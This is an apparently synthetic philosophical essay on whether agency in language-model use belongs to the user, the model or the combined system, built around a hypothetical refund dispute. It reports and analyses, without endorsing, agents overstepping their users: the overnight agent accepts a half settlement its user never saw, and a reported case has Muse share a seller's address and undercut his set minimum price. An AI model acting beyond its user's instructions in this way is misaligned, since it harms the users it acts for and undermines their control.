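# Do language models have agency, or does it belong to the user or the combined system?

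## What agency means, and what happens when someone uses a language model

Agency is the capacity to act for ends or reasons that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers disagree about what "one's own" requires, and so about which beings have agency. Adult humans have it and stones do not, but insects, companies and now language models are in dispute. A language model is a trained network that takes text and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do newer products that send email and buy things for their users. When a person works with one of these systems, the resulting letter, decision or purchase may be the person's doing, the model's, or something the two did together. Consciousness and moral status are separate questions, which matter here only where an argument about agency depends on them.

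Suppose Ana's internet provider has charged her 80 euros for a router she returned months ago, and she wants her money back. She could try to get it in three ways.

(a) She writes to the provider in an email program that completes her sentences. She types "I returned the router on", the program displays "the date shown on the enclosed receipt" in grey, and she presses a key to keep it. She reads the message through and sends it.

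(b) She describes the dispute to a chatbot and asks what to say. The chatbot writes a finished letter that ends with a threat to complain to the regulator, which she had not thought of doing. She likes the letter, changes one line and sends it.

(c) Ana gives an AI agent access to her email account, types "get my router money back" and goes to bed. Overnight, four messages go out from her address. The provider offers half the money as credit, and the fourth message accepts the offer. She never reads the messages.

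With the sentence completer, Ana seems to have done the writing, deciding and acting herself, except for a few words. With the chatbot, the model wrote most of the message and Ana sent it. The threat to the regulator is hard to attribute, since she approved it but did not think of it. In the overnight version, she decided that the money should come back but did almost nothing else, and she wrote none of the messages. Either something other than Ana decided to settle at half, or nobody did.

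### Actions and mere events

The entry *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a question from Ludwig Wittgenstein as the usual starting point for the subject: when I raise my arm, what is there besides the arm's going up? If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles her, something has happened to her but she has done nothing. The most widely held account of the difference goes back to a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On this standard account, behaviour is an action when a belief and a desire of the agent both make sense of it and cause it. Suppose Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. Both pairs would make sense of the trip, but only the pair that caused it explains it. Ana's pressing "send" is also an action, because she wanted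 her money and believed that a complaint would get it, and this desire and belief caused her to press the button.

One event can be described in several ways. In Davidson's example, a man moves his hand once and thereby flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." So if Ana skims past a sentence in the chatbot's letter that concedes a late fee, she unintentionally concedes the fee by pressing "send".

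In the overnight version, Ana's only relevant movements are the few keystrokes that start the system. Her action might extend from those keystrokes to all four messages, as the man's extended from the switch to the burglar. But an action naturally stops extending where another agent comes in. If Ana had asked her brother to deal with the provider, he would have been the one who wrote the letters. Much of the dispute about AI agents is over whether they are more like the switch or the brother.

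Davidson also saw that acting on purpose takes more than a belief and a desire that cause the right movement, because they can cause it in the wrong way. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he did not let go on purpose. One common fix, from Harry Frankfurt among others, is to require guidance, meaning that the agent's purpose keeps steering the behaviour while it goes on, so that the behaviour would change if circumstances did. A related fix, for the more distant results of what someone does, is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. Ana is asleep, so she isn't steering anything. When the provider offers half, something adjusts the reply, but it isn't a desire of hers. And her plan ("the agent will sort it out") was so vague that it is hard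 to say whether settling for half followed it.

The main rival to the standard account comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work, which explained intentional action through the special knowledge people have of what they are doing. By that measure, the overnight messages look even less like Ana's, since she does not know what is in them. The standard account also leaves open what it takes to have a belief or a desire. According to *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think it correct to attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and they have no obvious reason to exclude artificial systems. Most defenders of the standard account also require internal states with the right contents, and for them it is far from clear whether artificial systems have beliefs and desires.

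### Three senses of the word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which people use for at least three things.

In the weakest sense, to have agency is to cause effects, as fire does when it burns a log. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agency in this sense is virtually everywhere. Language models have it too. Showing that chatbots change what people buy or believe would establish only this kind of agency.

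In a stronger sense, an agent is something that pursues goals. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird adjust what they do to the circumstances in ways that bring a goal closer, which fire does not do. Engineers usually have this sense in mind. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. The program in Ana's inbox qualifies because it sent a message, registered the reply and then sent a different message.

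In its most demanding sense, agency means setting one's own goals. Ana, rather than the model, decided to seek the refund, and she can ask herself whether 80 euros is worth the trouble and drop the matter. Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their desires and care which ones they act on. Other writers trace goals to something more basic, an organism's need to stay alive. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own norms or goals.

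An engineer who calls the overnight program an agent and a philosopher who denies it may therefore both be right, each in their own sense. But some disagreements remain. People who agree to discuss agency as goal pursuit still disagree about whether the program has a goal or only behaves as if it does. There is also disagreement about whether an agent must originate goals, even among people who agree that the program originates none.

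### How a model, a chatbot and an AI agent work

The network at the bottom of all three of Ana's evenings performs one operation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

In an example from Barandiaran and Almendros, the model receives "Elephants don't play" and gives "chess" a high probability, because "Elephants don't play chess" is the title of a well-known robotics paper. A short piece of ordinary code then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by probability, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The longer sequence becomes the new input. A 300-word letter takes hundreds of these rounds, and the process ends when the code picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

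Billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, determine the probabilities it produces. Training sets these weights in two broad stages. In the first, a computer runs through an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjusts the weights at each point so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer has the model produce answers, scores them using human raters or automatic checks, and adjusts the weights to favor answers that score well. This stage accounts for much of the difference between a network that continues a question with more questions and one that answers it in the steady voice of a helpful assistant. It can also reward the model for completing long tasks. Both stages matter to later arguments because the first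 makes human writers the source of most of what a model can produce, and the second is the most likely source of anything like a goal.

The weights stay fixed after training, so Ana's conversation doesn't change them, and thousands of other people may be using the same weights at the same time. The network also carries nothing over from one exchange to the next, which is why Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, describes plain models as essentially stateless. Anything specific to Ana has to be in the input text, called the prompt.

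Ana's first two evenings differ mainly in the prompt. In the email program, the prompt is mostly her own half-finished sentence, and the output is a few words long. A chatbot's prompt contains instructions from the company that runs it, which Ana normally does not see, followed by the conversation so far, with a marker for each speaker. The software sends the entire conversation through the network again at every turn, so the chatbot appears to remember what she said five minutes ago.

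An AI agent needs one more component. Van Duijn and colleagues put it as an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and the harness is the code wrapped around it. The harness assembles the prompts, stores notes, runs tools and starts the next step without waiting for a person. For Ana the night might go like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from her instruction, any notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, such as searching the inbox or sending a message.
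2. The model's output contains a line in a fixed format that requests a search for the provider's name.
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, and adds the emails it finds to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. This time the output is a complaint together with a request to send it, and the harness sends it.
5. Some hours later the provider's offer arrives. The harness adds that too, and the cycle continues until an output declares the task finished.

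The harness need not contain anything about routers or refunds, and the network only produces probabilities. The system adjusts to the provider's offer because the harness and the network run in a loop, with the growing text as their shared record. In the simplest arrangement, only that text changes overnight. Van Duijn and colleagues note that some harnesses also use reinforcement learning to change the system's behaviour based on its results.

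Trott, who writes on language models and cognitive science, wants people to be careful about which of these things they are describing. A model connected to a calculator gets sums right that the model alone gets wrong, so anyone who concludes from this that "language models can do arithmetic" is crediting the wrong system. The claim that "the model settled Ana's dispute" needs the same care, because the bare network has no access to her email. Identifying the agent, if there is one, is a separate problem. Trott adds that "agent" in "language agent" indicates only whether and how far a model is connected to an outside environment, though the word may suggest intentions.

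### What AI agents on sale in late 2026 do

People can buy tools similar to the ones Ana uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature of Codex, the company's programming tool, that proposes the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the proposal and must still send it, much as Ana does with the sentence completer.

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, and Meta's rival product Muse are examples of the overnight version. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases for a user, depending on which accounts the user opens to them, and that they now come with the 20-dollar monthly subscription. A Dot runs on its own computer in the cloud and continues between conversations. It does some things without a specific request. The first example in OpenAI's *Bringing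 dots to more people in ChatGPT* is catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. When a Dot has no assignment, it searches the connected apps for useful things to do, but in that mode it can only read and cannot send messages, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

Ana's four unread messages would therefore need her permission in advance. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) reports that every payment requires the user's approval. It also reports that OpenAI has tightened its controls so that a Dot can, for example, draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. But users can loosen some controls. An OpenAI help page lists permission settings for ChatGPT's connected apps that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

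The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto man, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave out his home address and sent the buyer the message "Yep, I'm here!" A stranger turned up outside his house late at night. Robb had granted "always allow" permissions at the start but assumed that Muse would still check with him. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that he would take 100 dollars less than the minimum he had set. Sharing the address and accepting the offer fell within a permission Robb had given, even if he misunderstood it. Suggesting the lower price went against his instructions, so it is hard to describe as something he did through a tool, except unintentionally.

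The newspaper wrote that Muse "struck a deal on its own". That wording is weak evidence for or against Muse having agency, because people also say that a storm "decided" to turn north.

### Three candidate answers

The first answer is that the person acts, and the model is a tool that the person thinks and works with. The second is that the model, or the AI agent built around it, acts in its own right. The third is that person and model act as a combined system, because the model has become part of the person's mind, because the two act jointly, or because they make up a new agent.

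More than one of these answers can be true. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each of them acts, and on many accounts the pair acts too. When an employee signs a contract for a company, the signature can be both the employee's act and the company's. Someone might also give different answers for different cases, holding that the sentence completer is a tool, that Ana and the chatbot wrote the letter together, and that the overnight program settled the dispute itself. Or they might give different answers for different senses of agency. The answers conflict only when someone claims that one candidate acted and the others did not, for the same act and in the same sense of agency.

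## The view that the model is a tool within the user's thinking

The simplest of the three answers is that Ana did everything herself, with help. When an accountant works out a tax bill with a calculator, nobody gives the calculator a share of the credit. If a language model is the same sort of aid, only more versatile, then Ana wrote the letter to her internet provider and settled the dispute. The best-developed support for this answer comes from a philosophical debate about notebooks and pencils that began well before chatbots.

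### Rupert's embedded hypothesis

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the hypothesis of extended cognition, which holds that some tools are literally parts of their users' minds. Their best-known example is a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook, they argued, holds some of his beliefs. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert 2004) defends a more modest alternative, the hypothesis of embedded cognition. According to this hypothesis, thinking depends very heavily on things outside the body, often in unexpected ways, but takes place inside the person.

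Suppose a man wants to say something to his best friend, the only other person in the room. To find his friend, he only has to look for signs of life. He doesn't need to keep a detailed mental picture of the room and search it for something that matches his memory of the friend. His method depends on what is in the room, but Rupert sees no need to add that the room did some of his thinking.

Both hypotheses can accommodate cases like this, so Rupert compares them on other grounds. Everyone in the dispute already believes in people, tools and the interactions between them. Extended cognition adds a mind made up of a person and a tool, and it goes against the ordinary use of words such as "belief". Rupert thinks these changes are justified only if the larger unit explains something that the person and the tool, described separately, do not. He also rejects the idea that a tool must be part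 of someone's thinking because nobody can fully understand the thinking without it. A historian cannot fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

His main test is research on memory. In one kind of experiment, people memorise the names of married couples. The experimenter then says that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and people have to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first set because the old pairs interfere. In another experiment, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower found that people remembered a pair of words, such as "cow" and "ball", better when they made up a sentence connecting them than when they read a ready-made one. Rupert argues that someone who keeps the pairs in a notebook should show neither effect. Her old list doesn't interfere with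 the new one, and she can look up "ball" just as easily whether or not she wrote the sentence herself. He did not run the notebook versions, but it is hard to imagine different results. A psychologist who classed both notebooks and brains as "memory" would still have to distinguish them to explain these findings.

Rowlands (2009), in *The Extended Mind*, defends extension and objects that Rupert has assumed a strict standard for when two processes are of the same kind. The notebook qualifies as memory if memory is whatever stores information and makes it available, but not if memory must also show the finer effects. Rowlands concedes that his own side assumes the looser standard, so the dispute could end in a stalemate. Rupert's appeal to economy gives him some advantage there, since the burden of proof is on those who propose a new kind of mind.

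The memory evidence applies less well to chatbots. Rupert remarks that notepads do not generate associations by themselves, but this is most of what a language model does. Only experiments on models could show how closely their recall resembles a person's.

Another of Rupert's arguments fits chatbots better. Clark and Chalmers need a test for which tools are parts of a mind. If it is enough that a person has information within easy reach, relies on it and trusts it, then anyone with a phone and a directory service believes the correct number of every listed stranger, which is absurd. Clark and Chalmers considered also requiring that the person has consciously endorsed the information in the past. Rupert replies that endorsement happens inside the person, which leaves less reason to see the notebook as anything more than one of the "tools used by the mind, as opposed to parts of it". His description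 fits Ana's first two evenings. The grey words in the email program and the chatbot's text threatening a complaint to the regulator were both available to her, but she endorsed neither until she read and kept them.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object to Clark with a joke. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and they think Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician.

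Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring constitution from coupling. Two things are coupled when they affect each other, while constitution means that one thing is part of what another thing is. The nerve cells that end at a muscle are closely connected to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle, and their release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction. So even if Ana consulted a chatbot every hour and trusted it completely, it would not follow that the chatbot was part of her thinking.

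Rowlands denies that he and his allies have confused causing thinking with being part of it. He says they argue that some things long taken to be outside causes of thinking are really part of it. But he accepts that this argument needs the criterion Adams and Aizawa had demanded for what makes a process cognitive. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa maintains that even the simplest versions of the mistake remain common.

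Adams and Aizawa's criterion is that thinking involves content that does not derive from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree, they hold, is about a tree without any such agreement. Marks on paper have only conventional meaning, so on their view a person who does a long sum with a pencil does all of the thinking in her head. They think minds could in principle extend into tools but in fact don't, as one of them explained in the University of Delaware's *Prof's book examines where thought begins and ends*.

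Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. To show that brains process information differently from electronic devices, they pointed out that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones and computers could not. Phones can now do both. This doesn't undermine the objection about coupling, because a device can become far more capable without becoming part of anyone's mind.

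Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, consider the yes-or-no dispute outdated. To explain how people accomplish a task, researchers now work out what each component does, inside and outside the head, often without having to decide where the mind ends. That may be a good approach for psychology, but a complete diagram of the overnight system, including Ana, the network, the harness and the provider, would not by itself show who accepted 40 euros instead of 80.

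### From thinking to acting

Rupert, Adams and Aizawa were writing about where thinking takes place. The claim that agency stays with the user is about action, and it needs an argument of its own. A strong version has four premises:

1. The model runs only when someone calls it.
2. The end it serves is the user's.
3. Its output counts for something only once someone takes it up.
4. Something that a person uses in a process does not itself carry out the process.

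If all four are true, the user does all the writing, deciding and acting. They hold better on some of Ana's evenings than on others.

| Premise | Sentence completer | Chatbot | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only when called | Yes | Yes | True of the network, but Ana only starts the first run |
| The end is the user's | Yes | Yes for the refund, though the threat was new to her | Yes for the refund, doubtful for settling at half |
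| Needs someone to take it up | Yes | Yes | Not Ana |
| A used thing does not carry out the process | Plausible | Plausible | In dispute |

The argument is convincing for the sentence completer. The grey words appear because Ana is typing, they help her say what she was already saying, and they have no effect if she ignores them.

The chatbot's threat makes it somewhat harder to claim that the end is the user's, because Ana had never considered making one. But the threat was a means to the refund she wanted, and people often take means from other sources. Someone who plays an opening from a chess manual is still the one playing it. The letter also has no effect on the provider until Ana sends it, and she makes the threat hers by sending it.

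The overnight agent is harder to fit into this view. After Ana's first instruction, the harness calls the network repeatedly, and an email from the provider can start a run as easily as she can. OpenAI's Dots require even less user input, since they look for useful things to do when they have no assignment. Ana's goal, "Get my router money back", is also too vague to cover everything that happened, because it does not specify how much money would be enough or whether credit counts.

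The premise about uptake fails if the person who takes up the output has to be Ana. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, describes the industry's shift from systems that generate text to systems that carry out several steps across different applications. Much of their appeal is that nobody has to approve each step. A defender of the tool view might answer that the provider took up the message, because the acceptance would have achieved nothing if the provider had not treated it as Ana's. That is true, but it also applies to an acceptance that Ana writes by hand. And if the provider's complaints desk also runs on software, the credit could reach her account before any person had read the exchange.

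The defender could instead treat the settlement as an unintended result of Ana's keystrokes, like alerting the burglar in Davidson's example. But this assumes that no other agent acted between the keystrokes and the settlement, so it cannot be a reason to think that none did.

### Ana's brother

Suppose Ana's brother drafts a letter for her. He does nothing about the router until she asks him. The goal is hers, since he gains nothing from the refund, and his draft has no effect until she decides to send it. She is using him as people use a lawyer or a translator. He meets every condition in the argument, yet he is plainly an agent, because he thought about the case, chose the wording and wrote the draft.

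A successful argument that a chatbot is not part of Ana's mind leaves open whether the chatbot is an agent. Rupert's case against extension applies to Ana's brother as much as to a notebook, and being closely coupled to her does not make him part of her mind. A chatbot outside her mind could be a tool, like a pencil, or an agent, like her brother.

The weak point is the premise about use, because "use" has two senses. In the broad sense, it means employing something for a purpose, and people use lawyers in this sense even though lawyers act. The narrow sense covers only things that do not act in their own right, such as pencils. The premise is true in the narrow sense, but then showing that Ana merely used the chatbot requires first showing that the chatbot is not an agent, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

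Rupert's remarks on artificial intelligence support the same conclusion. He observes that researchers want a diagnostic program that can work with any patient, and have little interest in combining one program and one patient into a single system. He writes that the intelligence of such programs consists largely in their flexibility as self-contained units. On this view, a model is a separate system from its user. This falls far short of making the model an agent, but it removes one reason for denying that it could be one. In another paper, Adams and Aizawa also deny that the concept of cognition limits it to brains, and they compare the question to whether the concept of a penguin limits penguins to the Antarctic.

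The argument therefore needs a further premise, that models lack something which Ana's brother has and which acting in one's own right requires.

### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a means for people to draw on what other people have learned, as writing, print and libraries are, and that it is a mistake to think of them primarily as intelligent agents. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which turn information into simplified forms that people can work with. Just as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, a model condenses an enormous body of writing into something that a user can question and rearrange.

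Their example is close to Ana's second evening. They write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really in a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants and other letter writers, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this account, the threat to complain to the regulator, which Ana hadn't thought of, came from customers and consumer advocates who had written such things before. This weakens what looked like the best evidence that the chatbot contributed something of its own. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add in *AI as Social Technology* that researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace connections from an output back to individual texts and their authors.

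Still, Ana's brother also learned about regulators from other people, so having learned from others cannot be what disqualifies a model. The argument bears directly on agency only where Farrell and colleagues list what humans and other animals do. They perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Large models, Farrell and colleagues say, simply sample and generate text and images. They accept that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, but in 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from having them.

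In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) traces the idea to work by Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. Children learn by trying things out and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns about the world indirectly, from text people have written.

This describes a bare network better than it describes an AI agent. Ana's overnight program takes in what the provider does and responds to it, which is at least a modest way of perceiving and acting on a changing world. It also changes what it does when the offer arrives, even if its weights stay fixed. And when developers train a model by automatically checking whether its answers work, the model gets feedback other than human writing. The claim about new goals holds up best, since nothing in the overnight run suggests that the program took up a goal unrelated to Ana's refund. But ants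 building a nest do not seem to design new goals either, and they are agents in the weaker sense of pursuing goals.

The comparison with bureaucracies supports the tool view less than the comparison with libraries does. Farrell and Shalizi hold that markets and bureaucracies lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality, which roughly means having thoughts or aims about something, and that people habitually mistake them for agents. But many people would say that a government department decided to reject an application, and mean it literally, even though few would insist that a market wants something. Anyone who thinks organisations are agents could accept the comparison and conclude that a model is an agent too.

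### Can a library coin a name?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that the cultural technology view has to assume that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They then ask how a model's text could mean anything if this assumption is true.

Part of Lederman and Mahowald's answer supports the view. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy refers to Shakespeare although nobody meant to make it. The copy has derivative meaning, which it gets from a person who once meant something by the words. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can also have derivative meaning. Suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false, and perhaps nobody had ever written it, but it is meaningful because the program took both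 the words and the grammatical pattern from human writing. Language models preserve more than grammar. They produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish after training on gibberish. So the chatbot's letter could be original and suit Ana's case exactly without an author inside the model.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent a name for them and give true facts about them. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", whose career in the French Revolution matched Robespierre's. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so its reference could not have come from the training text.

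The user might supply the reference by intending the name, whatever it turns out to be, to stand for the person described. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if a random process had produced the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, with no user to intend it. They find it more promising that the reader supplies the reference. But a reader can also make sense of marks the wind has blown into sand, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think such marks mean anything.

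Ana's third evening could raise the same problem. Suppose the overnight program's notes label the half-refund "option B", and a later note records that option B is complete. Neither Ana nor anyone else sees the notes. If "option B" refers to the settlement, that reference didn't come from a user or a reader. A defender could reply that the people who built the harness intended its notes to be about something, much as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this reply for models in general. If one team had built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another had built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.

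They conclude that intentions in the model would explain such cases more simply. They take this as some evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives some weight to the theory that a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour. The evidence is modest because it comes from one reported exchange, a second test they expect models to pass, and judgments about reference that a firm defender of the library comparison could reject.

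A defender could supply the missing premise in other ways. One is to adopt Adams and Aizawa's criterion and argue that nothing in a network has content except by convention. The words in its output get their meaning by convention, but so do the words in a letter from Ana's brother, so the argument would have to be about the network's internal states. Adams and Aizawa's objection to Clark does not settle whether those states have content only by convention. A defender could also claim that only living things originate goals.

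Even if one of these premises is correct, it does not show that Ana made the overnight decision. She caused the settlement in the sense that she started the process that led to it. But she had never heard of the offer and might have refused it, so on the tool view nobody decided to accept 40 euros.

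## The view that an agent must sustain itself and set its own goals

Ana's brother and a chatbot can both draft a letter to her internet provider, but only the brother is clearly an agent. One explanation is that he has something to lose. He has to eat, earn a living and stay on good terms with his sister, and what he wants comes from needs like these. Nothing happens to the chatbot if Ana never gets her 80 euros back. Enactivists, who think the mind originates in the activity by which living things sustain themselves, have based a definition of agency on this idea.

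### A bacterium in sugar

The definition comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). Researchers in robotics and AI had already offered many definitions of an agent, but most relied on words such as "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. The paper derives three conditions from this idea: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

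Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds the membrane that separates it from everything else. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must draw their own boundaries, but not that every agent must, because a person who already has a boundary could draw one around something else. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity only from the people who recognise it.

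Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what it does. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't help much either, because a diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other:

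dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the agent's state, E is the environment's state, and Q is the set of conditions under which the agent and environment interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because each side's changes depend on both. The last line introduces an asymmetry, because the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. When the diver pushes off, a few muscle movements replace the conditions of standing with those of falling. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

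Normativity means that the system acts by a standard, or norm, of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person's own body, but it isn't an action, because it serves no norm of theirs.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that produces the parts the reactions need, including the membrane. The network would stop without food, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, regardless of what biologists think. The bacterium also changes its own situation by adjusting how often the filaments that propel it reverse their rotation. On average, this moves it to where there is more sugar, which keeps the network running.

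Barandiaran and colleagues compare it with cases that fall short:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
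| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under their full definition, the conditions belong together because an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. "Autonomous" here means that every process in the organisation's network depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down on its own.

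### From bacteria to habits

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency under this definition but not necessary, because the processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another.

Barandiaran and Almendros use habits to extend their account from bacteria to people. A habit persists through repetition. Playing the piano every evening, for example, maintains the skill that makes playing enjoyable, so it is hard to return after a year away. On their account, a person is a mesh of such habits, and acting on them maintains the person's identity much as eating maintains the bacterium. One of their own examples is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence about GPT right because doing philosophy well is part of the philosopher's identity.

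Ana's complaint fits this account. She may be someone who doesn't let companies get away with small overcharges, and by complaining she remains that sort of person, so she has more at stake than 80 euros. But not everything that serves her norms is her action. If a nurse looked after her in hospital, the care would be good for her, but the nurse would be the one acting.

### Does a language model qualify?

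Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on interactional asymmetry.

Language models most clearly fail the individuality condition. People build the model and maintain the machines it runs on, and the model's activity doesn't produce the model or even change it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform it and the hardware underneath. An agent can depend on others and still meet this condition. A kitten would die without its mother, but its body makes and repairs its own tissues. A file of weights can sit unused on a disk for years without falling apart, so it doesn't have to maintain itself.

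On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model's standards come from outside it. Developers choose the error measure that determines which changes to the weights count as improvements during training. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that the model's text shows signs of purpose. It is "purpose-structured", because the model learned from writing that people produced for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that make sense to people.

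Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but they also mention that developers now build self-evaluation into models that reason before answering. Such models can catch an error partway through a task without being asked. The argument does not depend on the claim, though, because enactivists care whether failure is bad for the system itself. A thermostat also corrects departures from a set temperature, but nobody takes that temperature to be the thermostat's own norm. Similarly, an uncorrected error in the letter could cost Ana money, but it would not change the model.

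Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less harshly on interactional asymmetry. A bare model only reacts, and they picture it as rolling downhill from the prompt to the next output. But its output returns to it as input, and a harness adds stored notes. They concede that a model can partly escape its reactive nature this way, since it changes the landscape it rolls through. They compare a model with such notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and recovers some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs.

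The overnight program might have done this. If it saved a note to itself to wait for the provider's reply and then ask for the full amount, the note would shape everything it did afterwards, much as pushing off shapes the rest of the dive. Ana's instruction started the process, but that shouldn't matter much, since the gliding bird also depends on the wind. Doing this still wouldn't make the program an agent, because all three conditions must hold together.

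Barandiaran and Almendros also describe AI agents as unreliable, which is no longer a fair description. They report that agents scored far behind humans on tests of carrying out tasks, and they imagine a baking program that makes a few errors and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. They thought it too early to say whether models could even operate as if they were agents. By late 2026, however, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

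The argument against agency doesn't depend on the remarks about performance. Barandiaran and Almendros say their test applies at a more fundamental level, and a bacterium passes it even though it cannot bake a cake. Better performance therefore cannot refute their conclusion. They grant that someone who thinks of minds as systems that process representations could comfortably call language models agents, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether the enactive definition is right.

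The success of language models does pose some difficulty for enactivists. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that they had long considered the language skills these models show impossible without sense-making, the activity through which a living being finds things good or bad for itself. They must now accept either that models engage in sense-making or that these skills don't require it. The essay accepts the first option, proposing that models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, and argues that the second would weaken the claim that human thought depends on lived experience.

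Barandiaran and Almendros in effect choose the second option, since on their view a model produces text that has the structure of purpose but no purpose behind it. They can reply that the skill still came from living people, through the texts those people wrote. That explains how the model's text got its structure, but enactivists still have to explain what lived experience contributes when a person writes the same letter.

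### An automaton that converses

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions from operations to describe what a language model does if it isn't an agent. An action has a goal that the agent itself defines. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state, but the goal comes from outside whatever carries it out. They call a job a "task" when either a person or a machine could do it. Accepting the provider's offer is such a task. It would have been an action if Ana's brother had done it, but the overnight program did it, so it was an operation.

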